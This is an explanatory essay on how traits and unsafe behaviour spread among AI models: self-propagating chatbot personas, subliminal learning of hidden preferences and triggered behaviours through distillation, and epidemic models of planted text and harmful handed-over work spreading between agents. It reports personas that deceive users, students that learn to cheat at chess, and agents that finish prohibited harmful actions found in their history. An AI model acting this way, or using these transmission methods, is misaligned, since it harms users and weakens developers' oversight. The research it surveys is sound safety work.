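It also lists reasons the predictions might fail. Patterns can recombine freely, a model can reason about how to spread, companies replace models within months, and people can change the whole environment. Evolution of harm in these ways also requires heredity, meaning that a seed from a harmful persona tends to produce another harmful persona.

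### What users believe

The LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist objected that *The Rise of Parasitic AI* examined the texts closely but hardly discussed what users believed about them. Nostalgebraist compared this to describing Christians while ignoring what they believe and treating the Bible as a text that reproduces by infecting people. Users who post a persona's manifesto may think they are helping a sentient being in trouble. If so, nostalgebraist argued, their behavior is better described as misguided altruism.

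Another commenter liked the approach because it left beliefs out. The commenter argued that successful variants will claim to be sentient and to deserve rights, whether or not the claims are true. Nostalgebraist replied that this argument already relies on psychology, because such claims spread through people who believe them and act on them. Without an account of which features make people pass a text on, a purely memetic analysis cannot predict what will spread.

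Lopez answered that the users' motives don't affect whether the persona is a parasite. She said an ant infected with the fungus *Cordyceps* might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She is right about the definition, because parasitism depends on harm, but her answer doesn't address the objection about prediction, which her own evidence supports. Users most often recovered after noticing a blatant lie, and one gave up after six months when a newer Claude model challenged the chatbot's claims. If belief keeps people posting, forecasters have to consider what could undermine that belief.

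*Persona Parasitology* partly avoids the objection because it makes predictions in advance. But these predictions are about broad types of variant. It suggests that get-rich-quick schemes, reactionary politics or extreme acceptance might work as well as mysticism, and it gives no way to tell which would work best.

The harm may also occur without a parasite. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that a chatbot that keeps agreeing can make even an ideally rational user very confident in a false belief. This can happen between one user and one chatbot, with no seed. However, this mechanism doesn't explain why so many of Lopez's users ended up with spirals.

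### What a seed carries

Sperber's test is whether a new persona gets its content from the seed or the seed only triggers content the model would supply anyway. A commenter on Lopez's post compared the second possibility to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion transmits little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. *Persona Parasitology* says in a footnote that prions may be a better analogy than viruses.

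Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models can produce such themes without a seed. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the company gave a model only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact with another instance of itself. The conversations drifted towards consciousness and spirituality, a pattern Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. CivAI reproduces one message in which a model gives thanks between rows of spiral emoji. Anthropic released these models in May 2025, so Reddit posts from April probably had little influence on their training.

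Other companies' models do something similar. According to *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of their dialogues and stayed there. These newer models could have learned about Spiral Personas from the internet. Google's older Gemma 3 4B is better evidence because its training data end in August 2024, and TechRepublic notes that Lopez induced similar behaviour in it. If she used a detailed seed, the result shows only that Gemma can follow one. A vague question about its identity would be a much stronger test.

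Not every model drifts in the same direction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared the emotional tone of six models early and late in conversations. The admiration score rose from 0.059 to 0.213 in Gemini Flash Lite and from 0.026 to 0.136 in Qwen 3.5, but fell slightly in Grok 4.1, from 0.037 to 0.029. These scores measure admiration rather than mysticism, but the difference suggests that where a model ends up depends on its training as well as the length of the conversation.

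The subject of the conversation may also bring these themes out. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience* found that when models from several companies were prompted to attend to their own processing, their descriptions resembled one another more than their answers in the control conditions did. Many Spiral Personas began with users asking a chatbot about its identity or consciousness.

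Seeds can still transmit a topic. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts over several generations and kept those that best spread a chosen belief among AI agents. In one run, where the belief was a devotion to whales, agents that had started on a coding task ended up with a whale-recording project in their memory files, which they were unlikely to have invented by themselves. But language about consciousness, persistence and resonance appeared largely regardless of the belief. Even a prompt for German supremacy included the claim that the agent's architecture "now resonates" with the cause. This style therefore probably came from the models, and much of it may have come from Kimi K2.5, the model that rewrote the prompts.

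Spores presumably transmit more than seeds because they describe a particular character. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several conversations, revising it as they went. One of Lopez's commenters reported that a single short text produced the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, while models that reason before answering tended to drop it. A fair test of whether a text transmits a persona also needs output from the same models without the text. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collected stories from 12 models, both with the leaked instructions for Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, and with no instructions. The leaked instructions may have transmitted the features that appear only in the stories written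 with them.

Messages written entirely in symbols seem to convey very little meaning. Lopez asked several models to translate one. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced loosely similar advice about freedom and reflection, Kimi K2 wrote about protecting human imagination from machines, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied seeing any meaning in it, which Lopez considered a lie. Lopez called the fidelity "rather poor".

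Most likely, names and individual traits pass through spores, while the mystical themes come mostly from the models. Selection could still have some effect, since users may prefer some seeds to others. But if the models keep reverting to the same themes, those themes have little lasting variation for selection to act on.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The two accounts differ about what should happen after GPT-4o is retired. If the model produced most of the personas, new cases should fall and stay low unless another model has the same tendency. If the personas spread like parasites, users should carry them to other models, and those users' seeds should keep producing new cases there. Lopez had found transfers to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, so personas could move between models.

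Both processes can operate at once, and the reproduction number, R0, shows how much each contributes. When R0 is below 1, each spontaneous case leads to an outbreak of 1/(1 − R0) cases on average, so the share of all cases due to transmission is R0. If R0 were 0.1, 9,000 of 10,000 cases would have arisen spontaneously, and if it were 0.5, 5,000 would have.

About half of the seeds Lopez tried worked, so a typical case would have to get more than two people to try one before R0 could exceed 1. Those people would also have to become devoted posters. That seems unlikely for most accounts. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports, citing The Verge, that many of them drew little or no engagement. A few popular accounts could still have produced many cases.

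The model's first withdrawal was brief, ending for paying subscribers on 9 August 2025, as Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes. Lopez observed a noticeable cooling that month, though new cases still appeared. By March 2026, about half the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, says posts fell sharply after the model's final retirement in February. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* considered the end of new cases at scale the clearest evidence that no transferable personality was driving them.

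The origin of the cases also favours a common cause. Nearly all the cases Lopez found involved ChatGPT, although one user seemed to have used only DeepSeek. If seeds were the main source, and they work on many models, there should have been more cases among people who had never used ChatGPT.

None of this is decisive, because a parasite also declines when it loses its best host. Press coverage of AI delusions may have put people off, and some users probably got bored. Others were unwilling to let GPT-4o go. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported three days before the model's retirement that some users were building their own versions. Newer models can still produce similar personas under some conditions, so GPT-4o may have differed mainly in how readily it produced them.

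Lopez said in 2026 that about half of the accounts she originally recorded were still active. This doesn't show that the personas are still spreading, because an old account can keep posting without creating a new case, just as someone with a chronic infection can stay ill for years without infecting anyone else. A monthly count of new cases among people who had never used GPT-4o could show whether the personas are still reaching new people, but nobody appears to have published one.

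Controlled conversations can measure the model's contribution without relying on Reddit. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 to see how far the models encouraged or resisted disordered thinking. A similar experiment, run with and without seeds, could compare the model's effect with that of the seed text.

### The predictions at the end of 2026

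| Prediction | Evidence so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Strains specialise | Press accounts from August and September 2026 still describe one mystical style, and many early dyads used several routes | No support yet |
| Useful features persist and decorative ones drift | Requests for continuity recur, but so do spirals and talk of resonance | The second half looks doubtful |
| Countermeasures lead to evasion | Users founded their own forums after moderators removed their posts | No proper test |
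| Harm splits into mild and severe | Nobody has measured harm across a representative set of cases | Untested |
| Personas that prompt posting harm users more than private ones | Nobody has compared the two groups | Untested |

The deadline for the prediction about strains has arrived, but the press accounts are weak evidence because they mostly cover 2025. According to the post, specialisation might also take longer if few people were affected, which is reasonable biology because a small population passes through few rounds of copying. But by the post's own standard, the framing would then be of little use for predicting what happens next.

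Even the features that did recur are not clear evidence of selection. Lopez suggests that a model that writes about the "ache" may be predicting how a person would feel in its situation. Models could then express the same longing without inheriting it from an earlier persona. For selection to occur, seeds that express the longing would have to leave more working copies than otherwise similar seeds that don't.

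The new forums show that users can respond to moderation, but people planned that response. To test for evasion by selection, researchers would need samples of seeds from before and after a particular filter came into use. If selection were at work, the later seeds would get past the filter more often, and they would descend from the few earlier ones that already could.

Spread through training data is the hardest route to judge from the decline in posts, because its effects would appear only in later models. Many of the manifestos were explicitly written to influence those models, and Lopez recommends that companies remove such texts from their training data. To test for such an effect, researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with the manifestos and one without, and let each talk to itself. If both drifted to spirals equally often, the manifestos would not have contributed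 to the drift.

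## Traits passed from model to model

Arguments based on natural selection and arguments based on memes both assume that traits are inherited. Developers can make a new model resemble an old one by copying the old model's weights or by training the new model on text the old one generated.

A copied model inherits its parent's weights exactly, until someone trains the copy further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among some two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Models adapted from the same parent were more alike than random pairs, and models grew less alike with each generation of separation. But the comparison used the models' metadata and written descriptions, and a developer can copy a description even when the model's behaviour has changed.

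Inheritance through text is harder to see. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually to get a smaller or cheaper product. Developers also use models to write synthetic training data, which OpenAI lists among the data used to train GPT-5.5. If a teacher has an unwanted trait, the obvious precaution is to delete every example that shows it.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

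In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this precaution can fail. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. The basic experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), it removed 23 to 38% of the data in the original experiments.
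4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student tends to name the teacher's favourite. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained another student on lists from a model without the trait. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a general tendency to misbehave.

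Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with publicly available models and added actors and politicians, training each student on 10,000 lists. In their most dramatic case, Qwen2.5-7B students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on lists from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control students. A statistical test for telling the teachers' lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a stricter filter would have had little difference to detect.

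The effect was uneven, however. When the teacher favored elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named that animal less often than control students did. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. After training, Qwen students in the animal experiments also gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%.

### Why the starting weights matter

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation: under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction if both started from the same weights.

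A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's unrelated answers. The model's answer to a question about numbers is u + v, and its liking for owls is u. The teacher and student both start with u and v at 0. Raising the teacher's u to 1 makes it like owls and also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student is then trained only to give the number answer 1. Because u and v affect that answer equally, training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although its training never mentioned owls.

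Suppose another student comes from a different base model, in which the number answer is v − u. Training it to answer 1 raises v to 0.5 and lowers u to −0.5. This student gives the same number answer, but its preference for owls has fallen.

The general argument takes one line. Let d be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that records how much each weight affects the outputs. If training penalises squared errors and the changes are small, the student's first step is ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

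d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This overlap can't be negative, whatever questions the training data contain, and it is positive if the teacher's change affects its answers to them at all. It may still be too small to notice. The formula also assumes that teacher and student have the same J and the same initial outputs, so it gives no guarantee for models with different starting weights. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding, recounted in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

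### A cue or a copy

Sperber's question about the song at the party applies here too. The student might acquire a new trait from the teacher, or the numbers might only bring out a trait the student already had.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second possibility. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and training a student on the numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activity as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed on. The directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs were too weak to change Qwen's answers, and preferences for those animals did not transfer. So the student apparently needs a usable representation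 of the trait before training.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a teacher model could pass on information that was new to the student. They trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, an arbitrary function that no model could have encountered before. They then trained the student on the teacher's word lists and general answers, with digits and task-related words removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data, so the student had received new information. This worked only when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

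Three other traits passed on partially.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a man's name or none |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The letter-counting student learned from ordinary text, while the other two learned from probabilities attached to number sequences. The French result is the most troubling because a tester who never tried a woman's name would have found nothing wrong with that student.

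### How far the effect reaches

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains an adapter and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and vanished when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. After training with an instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT, one set of Qwen students named wolves in 97.9% of answers when the test used the same instruction, but in 0.9% when the test introduced the model as Qwen.

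Tang and colleagues got a preference to pass while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so "artifact" is too strong. The sensitivity to wording still matters, because a trait that appears only under one instruction may be absent from most uses of the model, and tests that use other instructions may miss it.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, which Cloud and colleagues had not. Tang's team trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

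| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

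The effect therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is usually small without them. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. Lists that kept only these frequencies, with the numbers in random order, still produced 40 to 92% of the effect between copies of the same model in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

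Traits pass between different models more easily when the training data carry more information. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, students wrote their own text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities included those for words such as "bear", and transfer fell sharply in tests that left out animal names. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misbehaviour can also pass when the teacher only scores what the student writes.

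Another method uses pairs of better and worse answers, which developers use to teach models what people prefer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on selected pairs made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned. The pairs were chosen based on how telling a teacher model to show the trait would shift its preference between the two answers. Someone has to make that selection, so the result is more relevant to sabotage than to accidental inheritance.

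Evolution requires traits to be inherited over more than one generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed traits down chains in which each student taught the next. If a trait reached the first student, it weakened slowly over later generations but remained detectable. For simple preferences, the main obstacle may therefore be passing the trait to the first student. Skills could fade faster. The letter-counting student kept about 48% of its teacher's improvement, and if every later student kept the same share of its own teacher's improvement, less than 3% would remain after five generations.

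### Knowledge lost by chance

Chains of models can change a great deal without any selection. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later model on text written by the one before. After twelve generations, only 20% of the original rare words remained in the training text. A calculation with no adjustable settings treated each generation's text as a random draw of words from the text before, so rare words sometimes went missing by chance. It predicted the losses to within 3 percentage points at every generation. Biologists call this kind of random change neutral drift. When fresh human writing made up 30% of each generation's text, lost words could return, and 75% of the rare words were present after twelve generations.

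A pretrained language model, OPT-125m, kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Every generation started afresh from the model's original weights, and Le suspects that these weights kept supplying the missing words. The weights are a common cause of every generation's text, and anyone who looked only at the text could mistake their effect for faithful copying from one generation to the next.

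### What survives retelling

Researchers have also had models pass a text down a chain without any training, as in the game of telephone. These experiments test whether models preserve the text's content or shift it towards forms they tend to produce, but they provide no evidence about changes to weights.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave six models 20 human-written texts and ran each chain for 50 steps. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each property of the text, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts its final value from its initial value. A slope of 1 means the differences between the original texts survive in full, and a slope of 0 means every chain ends at the same value. Biologists use the same kind of slope to measure heritability, as in the example of wealth passed from parents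 to children.

A strong pull over a whole chain can be hard to see in a single step. If the pull is the same at every step, a slope of 0.1 after 50 retellings means a slope of about 0.955 per retelling, which looks like good copying.

Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell to almost zero very quickly. Positivity changed little when models only rephrased texts, but much more when they had greater freedom, and freer tasks generally produced stronger attraction. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them. In both Llama models, positivity settled around two values instead of one. Selection needed at least two attractors to work in Henrich and Boyd's model of beliefs about the Moon, so this is one of the few results here in which selection might have lasting variation to act on.

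Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026) used longer chains and a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. It tracked 26 details of an invented news story about library repairs through 100 retellings in each of 100 separate chains. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain, but the exact vote survived in only 30%. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step. The losses were partly due to the prompt, which told the model to share "the important parts". A request for an exact copy would presumably have preserved far more.

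The instruction explains less of the change in tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all were close to 4.4. The range had shrunk by 87.5%, though the texts that began as confident still ended slightly higher. So the level of certainty came mostly from the model, whereas the chains copied the city's name, which the model could not have guessed.

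Different models can settle into the same pattern, so two companies' models may write alike even if neither learned from the other. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times and found that they soon alternated between two similar versions. The alternation continued even when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen took turns. The researchers always passed on the most probable of ten candidates, which favours repetition, but making the writing more random did not end the pattern.

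### The goblins

In the best-documented case of an unwanted habit in a commercial family of models, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and it rose further with GPT-5.4.

The variation arose during training, when a model produces many answers to the same task, some of which happened to mention creatures. The selection came from a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made its rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

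The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. As mentions of goblins became more common in training with the Nerdy instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

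This looks like inheritance through training data, but GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have learned the habit again from the same reward. OpenAI does not report training a version without the reused examples, a comparison that would show how much they contributed.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins in Codex, its coding tool. In terms of the Price equation, removing the reward ends the selection, while the filter acts through the transmission term by making a model's successors less goblin-prone than the model itself. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that goblin-prone models won more users. Selection acted on answers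 during training, and OpenAI was able to stop it because it could see the problem.

### What selection could build on

AI models can inherit traits from one another, but how accurately depends heavily on the route. Only copying a model's weights is accurate enough to preserve a complicated strategy over many generations, and developers largely control who can copy the weights of their own commercial models. A visible habit can pass to any model trained on text that contains it, and developers can search for it. A hidden preference passes mainly between models built on the same base model, often incompletely and sometimes not at all.

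Selection must be strong to spread a trait that only some students inherit. If a hidden trait reaches only half of the students that a carrier teaches, and other teachers never produce it, carriers must teach more than twice as many students as their rivals for the trait to spread. The experiments on subliminal learning show that students can inherit traits, but not that any trait gives a model more descendants, because the researchers decided how many students each teacher had.

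Because transmission depends on a shared base, a hidden trait is more likely to stay within one company's family of models, or among the many adaptations of a popular public model, than to spread across the industry. Hendrycks expects harmful traits to spread across an industry as companies copy what works for their rivals, which can happen when engineers see a profitable trick and imitate it. A developer can reduce the risk of inheriting a hidden trait by using a teacher with a different base, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not a complete defence. Filtering the teacher's text is a weaker precaution. The developer also has to test the student, including under instructions and triggers that nobody expects to matter.

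## Unsafe behaviour passed between agents in experiments

Traits can pass between models through training, but agents can also affect one another while they work, through messages, shared files and saved notes. This can change their behaviour within minutes without changing their weights. Since 2024, researchers have tested how far a planted idea or a piece of unsafe work spreads this way.

### A million agents and one image

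Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated populations of agents that chatted in pairs and showed each other images. They planted an image designed to make agents produce a particular harmful sentence. In a run with a million agents, nearly all had produced it before the 32nd round. The abstract describes an outbreak from a single agent, but this run started with the image in 1,024 agents to save computing time.

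In each round, the computer split the agents at random into questioners and answerers and paired them off. Each questioner picked an image from its memory and showed it to its partner, who stored it. An agent's memory usually held ten images, and each new one pushed out the oldest, so an infected agent recovered once the planted image dropped out. If c is the share of agents that carry the image, the expected change in one round is

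Δc = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. While carriers are rare, an infected agent passes the image on an average of β/2 times per round, because it asks questions in only half the rounds. It stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R0 is β/(2γ), and the image spreads only if β is greater than 2γ.

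If every showing succeeds and no agent recovers, the number of carriers at first grows by 50% a round. A thousandfold increase then takes about 17 rounds, whether from a thousand agents to a million or from a million to a billion, so the time needed grows with the logarithm of the population. Gu and colleagues' formula, which treats time as continuous, gives 14 rounds instead of 17.

This curve depends on random mixing, because early carriers then almost always meet partners without the image, and the image never gets stuck in a group whose members have all seen it.

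The curve also depends on the size of each agent's memory. An agent asks about as often as it answers, so with ten slots it can show the image about ten times before losing it, and with two slots about twice. In runs with 256 agents and one version of the image, 54% of agents were showing symptoms after 16 rounds with two slots, 88% with six and 78% with ten. The figure was lower with ten slots than with six because a larger memory also holds more ordinary images that an agent may pick instead.

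The equation assumes a constant recovery rate, and with an R0 of 2 it predicts that infection will level off at half the population. But infection reached 90% in the two-slot population after about 23 rounds. Recovery probably slowed as the image became common, because infected agents kept receiving fresh copies from one another.

### Less convenient kinds of contact

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) still uses essentially the same equation for random pairs. Other researchers have tried settings closer to how people use agents.

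*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that could not message each other and were connected only through documents their users shared. After reading a document infected with planted text, assistants adopted the planted goal in 69 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. An outside service restored the planted text whenever an infected assistant sent the service a new document, so the results don't show how accurately assistants would copy the text unaided.

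In larger simulations with 30 assistants each, the number infected grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. Assistants infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average later fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Growth may have looked linear partly because the population was small. Each run began with three infected documents, and growing from three cases to thirty takes little more than three doublings, so exponential growth would be hard to see.

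Individual assistants also differed widely from these averages. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections. With spread this uneven, many outbreaks would end with the first case even if each case caused well over one new infection on average.

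Papadopoulos and colleagues measured transmission one step at a time, using agents that met briefly and then lost everything except their files. As with self-copying models, an idea that passes on with probability p tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. For instructions to carry out a particular action, p was 55% among agents that had saved the instructions in a file loaded at the start of every session, and 17% among agents that had saved them elsewhere. For the instructions to spread, each infected agent would need to meet about two others in the first case and about six in the second.

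How well ideas spread depended heavily on the setting. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Agents with work to do often failed to pass the instructions on, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped transmission almost completely. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the instructions, so recovery can also spread through contact. When ideas had to travel through posts on a simulated social network, the researchers' usual methods failed to produce one that spread.

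The content could also change as it spread. In one chain, a message about agents' dependence on American technology became one about keeping Linux computers stable. A count of "infected" agents would have stayed high even though the original belief had disappeared.

### The epidemic model of agent sessions

All these experiments used an image or text designed to spread. After incidents in which AI agents coordinated on shared message boards, Tencent Zhuque Lab asked in September 2026 whether unsafe behaviour could also spread without one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* describes three processes.

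1. **Seeding.** A session with a legitimate task becomes unsafe by itself, for example by planning to steal the answers to a problem.
2. **Contagion.** Another session receives the unsafe plan and continues it.
3. **Recovery.** An unsafe session corrects itself, or its operator isolates or resets it.

A session is susceptible while its working text is clean, exposed once it has received an unsafe plan, infected once it continues the plan, and recovered once it has stopped. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, and a reset session becomes susceptible again. The researchers call seeding "accidental mutation", but the model contains no natural selection because no variant outcompetes another.

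Even rare seeding is almost certain to happen somewhere if agents make enough decisions. If each of M independent decisions has a chance p of starting unsafe behaviour, the chance of at least one seed is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in 100,000, a population that makes 100,000 decisions has a 63% chance of producing at least one seed.

What happens next depends on the reproduction number:

R0 = d × q

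Here d is the average number of handovers (transfers of work or messages to another session) that an infected session makes before it recovers, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. If an infected session makes two handovers an hour and stays infected for two hours, d is 4. If q is 40%, R0 is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

When a population contains several types of model, the researchers take each pair of types and multiply the number of handovers from one type to the other by the chance that the recipient adopts the behaviour. The results form a table called the next-generation matrix. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which is roughly the factor by which cases multiply per generation in the long run.

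Suppose every infected session makes three handovers. Model A adopts unsafe behaviour 40% of the time and model B 10% of the time.

| Who receives the handovers | R0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both models equally | 0.75 | Outbreaks die out |
| Only sessions of the sender's own model | 1.2 | Behaviour can spread among A sessions |
| Only sessions of the other model | 0.6 | Outbreaks die out |

The average chance of adoption across the two models is 25% in every row, so an operator who knew only that average would miss the danger in the second.

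### What agents did with inherited work

To measure adoption, the Tencent researchers built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated tasks ranging from customer refunds to the shutdown of a model. Each task gave the agent two tools for inspecting the situation, plus one action that did harm and one that resolved the problem safely. They ran every task once under each of three conditions.

- **Normal task.** The agent received a legitimate request.
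- **Direct request.** The agent received a request for the harmful action.
- **Inherited work.** The agent received the record of a session that had accepted the same harmful request, inspected the situation and prepared the harmful action. The only new message was "Continue".

A Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals wrote the unsafe records. Harm counted only if a protected log showed that the new agent had carried out the prohibited action itself. The main results come from four combinations of model and provider.

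| Route | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited work | Increase over direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

A model that usually refuses a harmful request may therefore still finish harmful work that is already under way. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek, which did harm in nine scenarios only after inheriting the work. There was no scenario where it complied with the direct request but avoided harm after inheriting the work. Qwen's 5-point difference comes from two scenarios that got worse and one that got better, so it could easily be chance. Two other routes received the prepared action as ordinary text, and their results went in the same direction.

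The researchers then shortened the records to find out which part mattered. DeepSeek did no harm when given 25%, 50% or 75% of the record, but did harm in 85% of cases when given all of it. With the shortened records it never completed the safe action either, but ran out of time or stopped with the task unresolved, so it had not recovered. The smaller GLM model did harm in six of 60 shortened cases, and in all six the record ended with a complete tool call (an instruction ready to run). A fully prepared action seems to have more influence than a long but unfinished argument for it.

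The recipient received the record, including the original harmful request, as its own earlier history. The benchmark therefore shows that agents often continue unsafe work they find in their own history. Agents might defer less to a message that plainly came from another agent.

Contagion also needs a path between sessions, and the researchers checked separately whether one existed. In the default set-up of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network. The set-up of another tool, Harbor, blocked this. The checks involved no AI model and the researchers supplied the address, so they don't show whether an agent would find the path by itself.

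### How many handovers an outbreak would need

If the harm rates after inherited work were the true chances of adoption, a 40% rate would give an R0 of 0.4 × d, where d is the average number of handovers an infected session makes. The behaviour would then spread only if d were above 2.5. At a 95% rate, d would need to be above about 1.05.

Even when R0 is below 1, one session can easily affect another. If a session hands its work to two others, and each has a 40% chance of continuing the unsafe part, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. R0 in this case is 0.8, so outbreaks would die out after five cases on average.

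The Tencent researchers decline to estimate R0 from their results, for good reasons. They deliberately used a modified model to write the unsafe records, and natural failures may look different. They also did not measure whether agents that did harm passed the behaviour on. If only half of them did, the threshold at 40% would rise from 2.5 handovers to five. Nor did they measure how many handovers an infected session would make in practice, or how soon it would recover.

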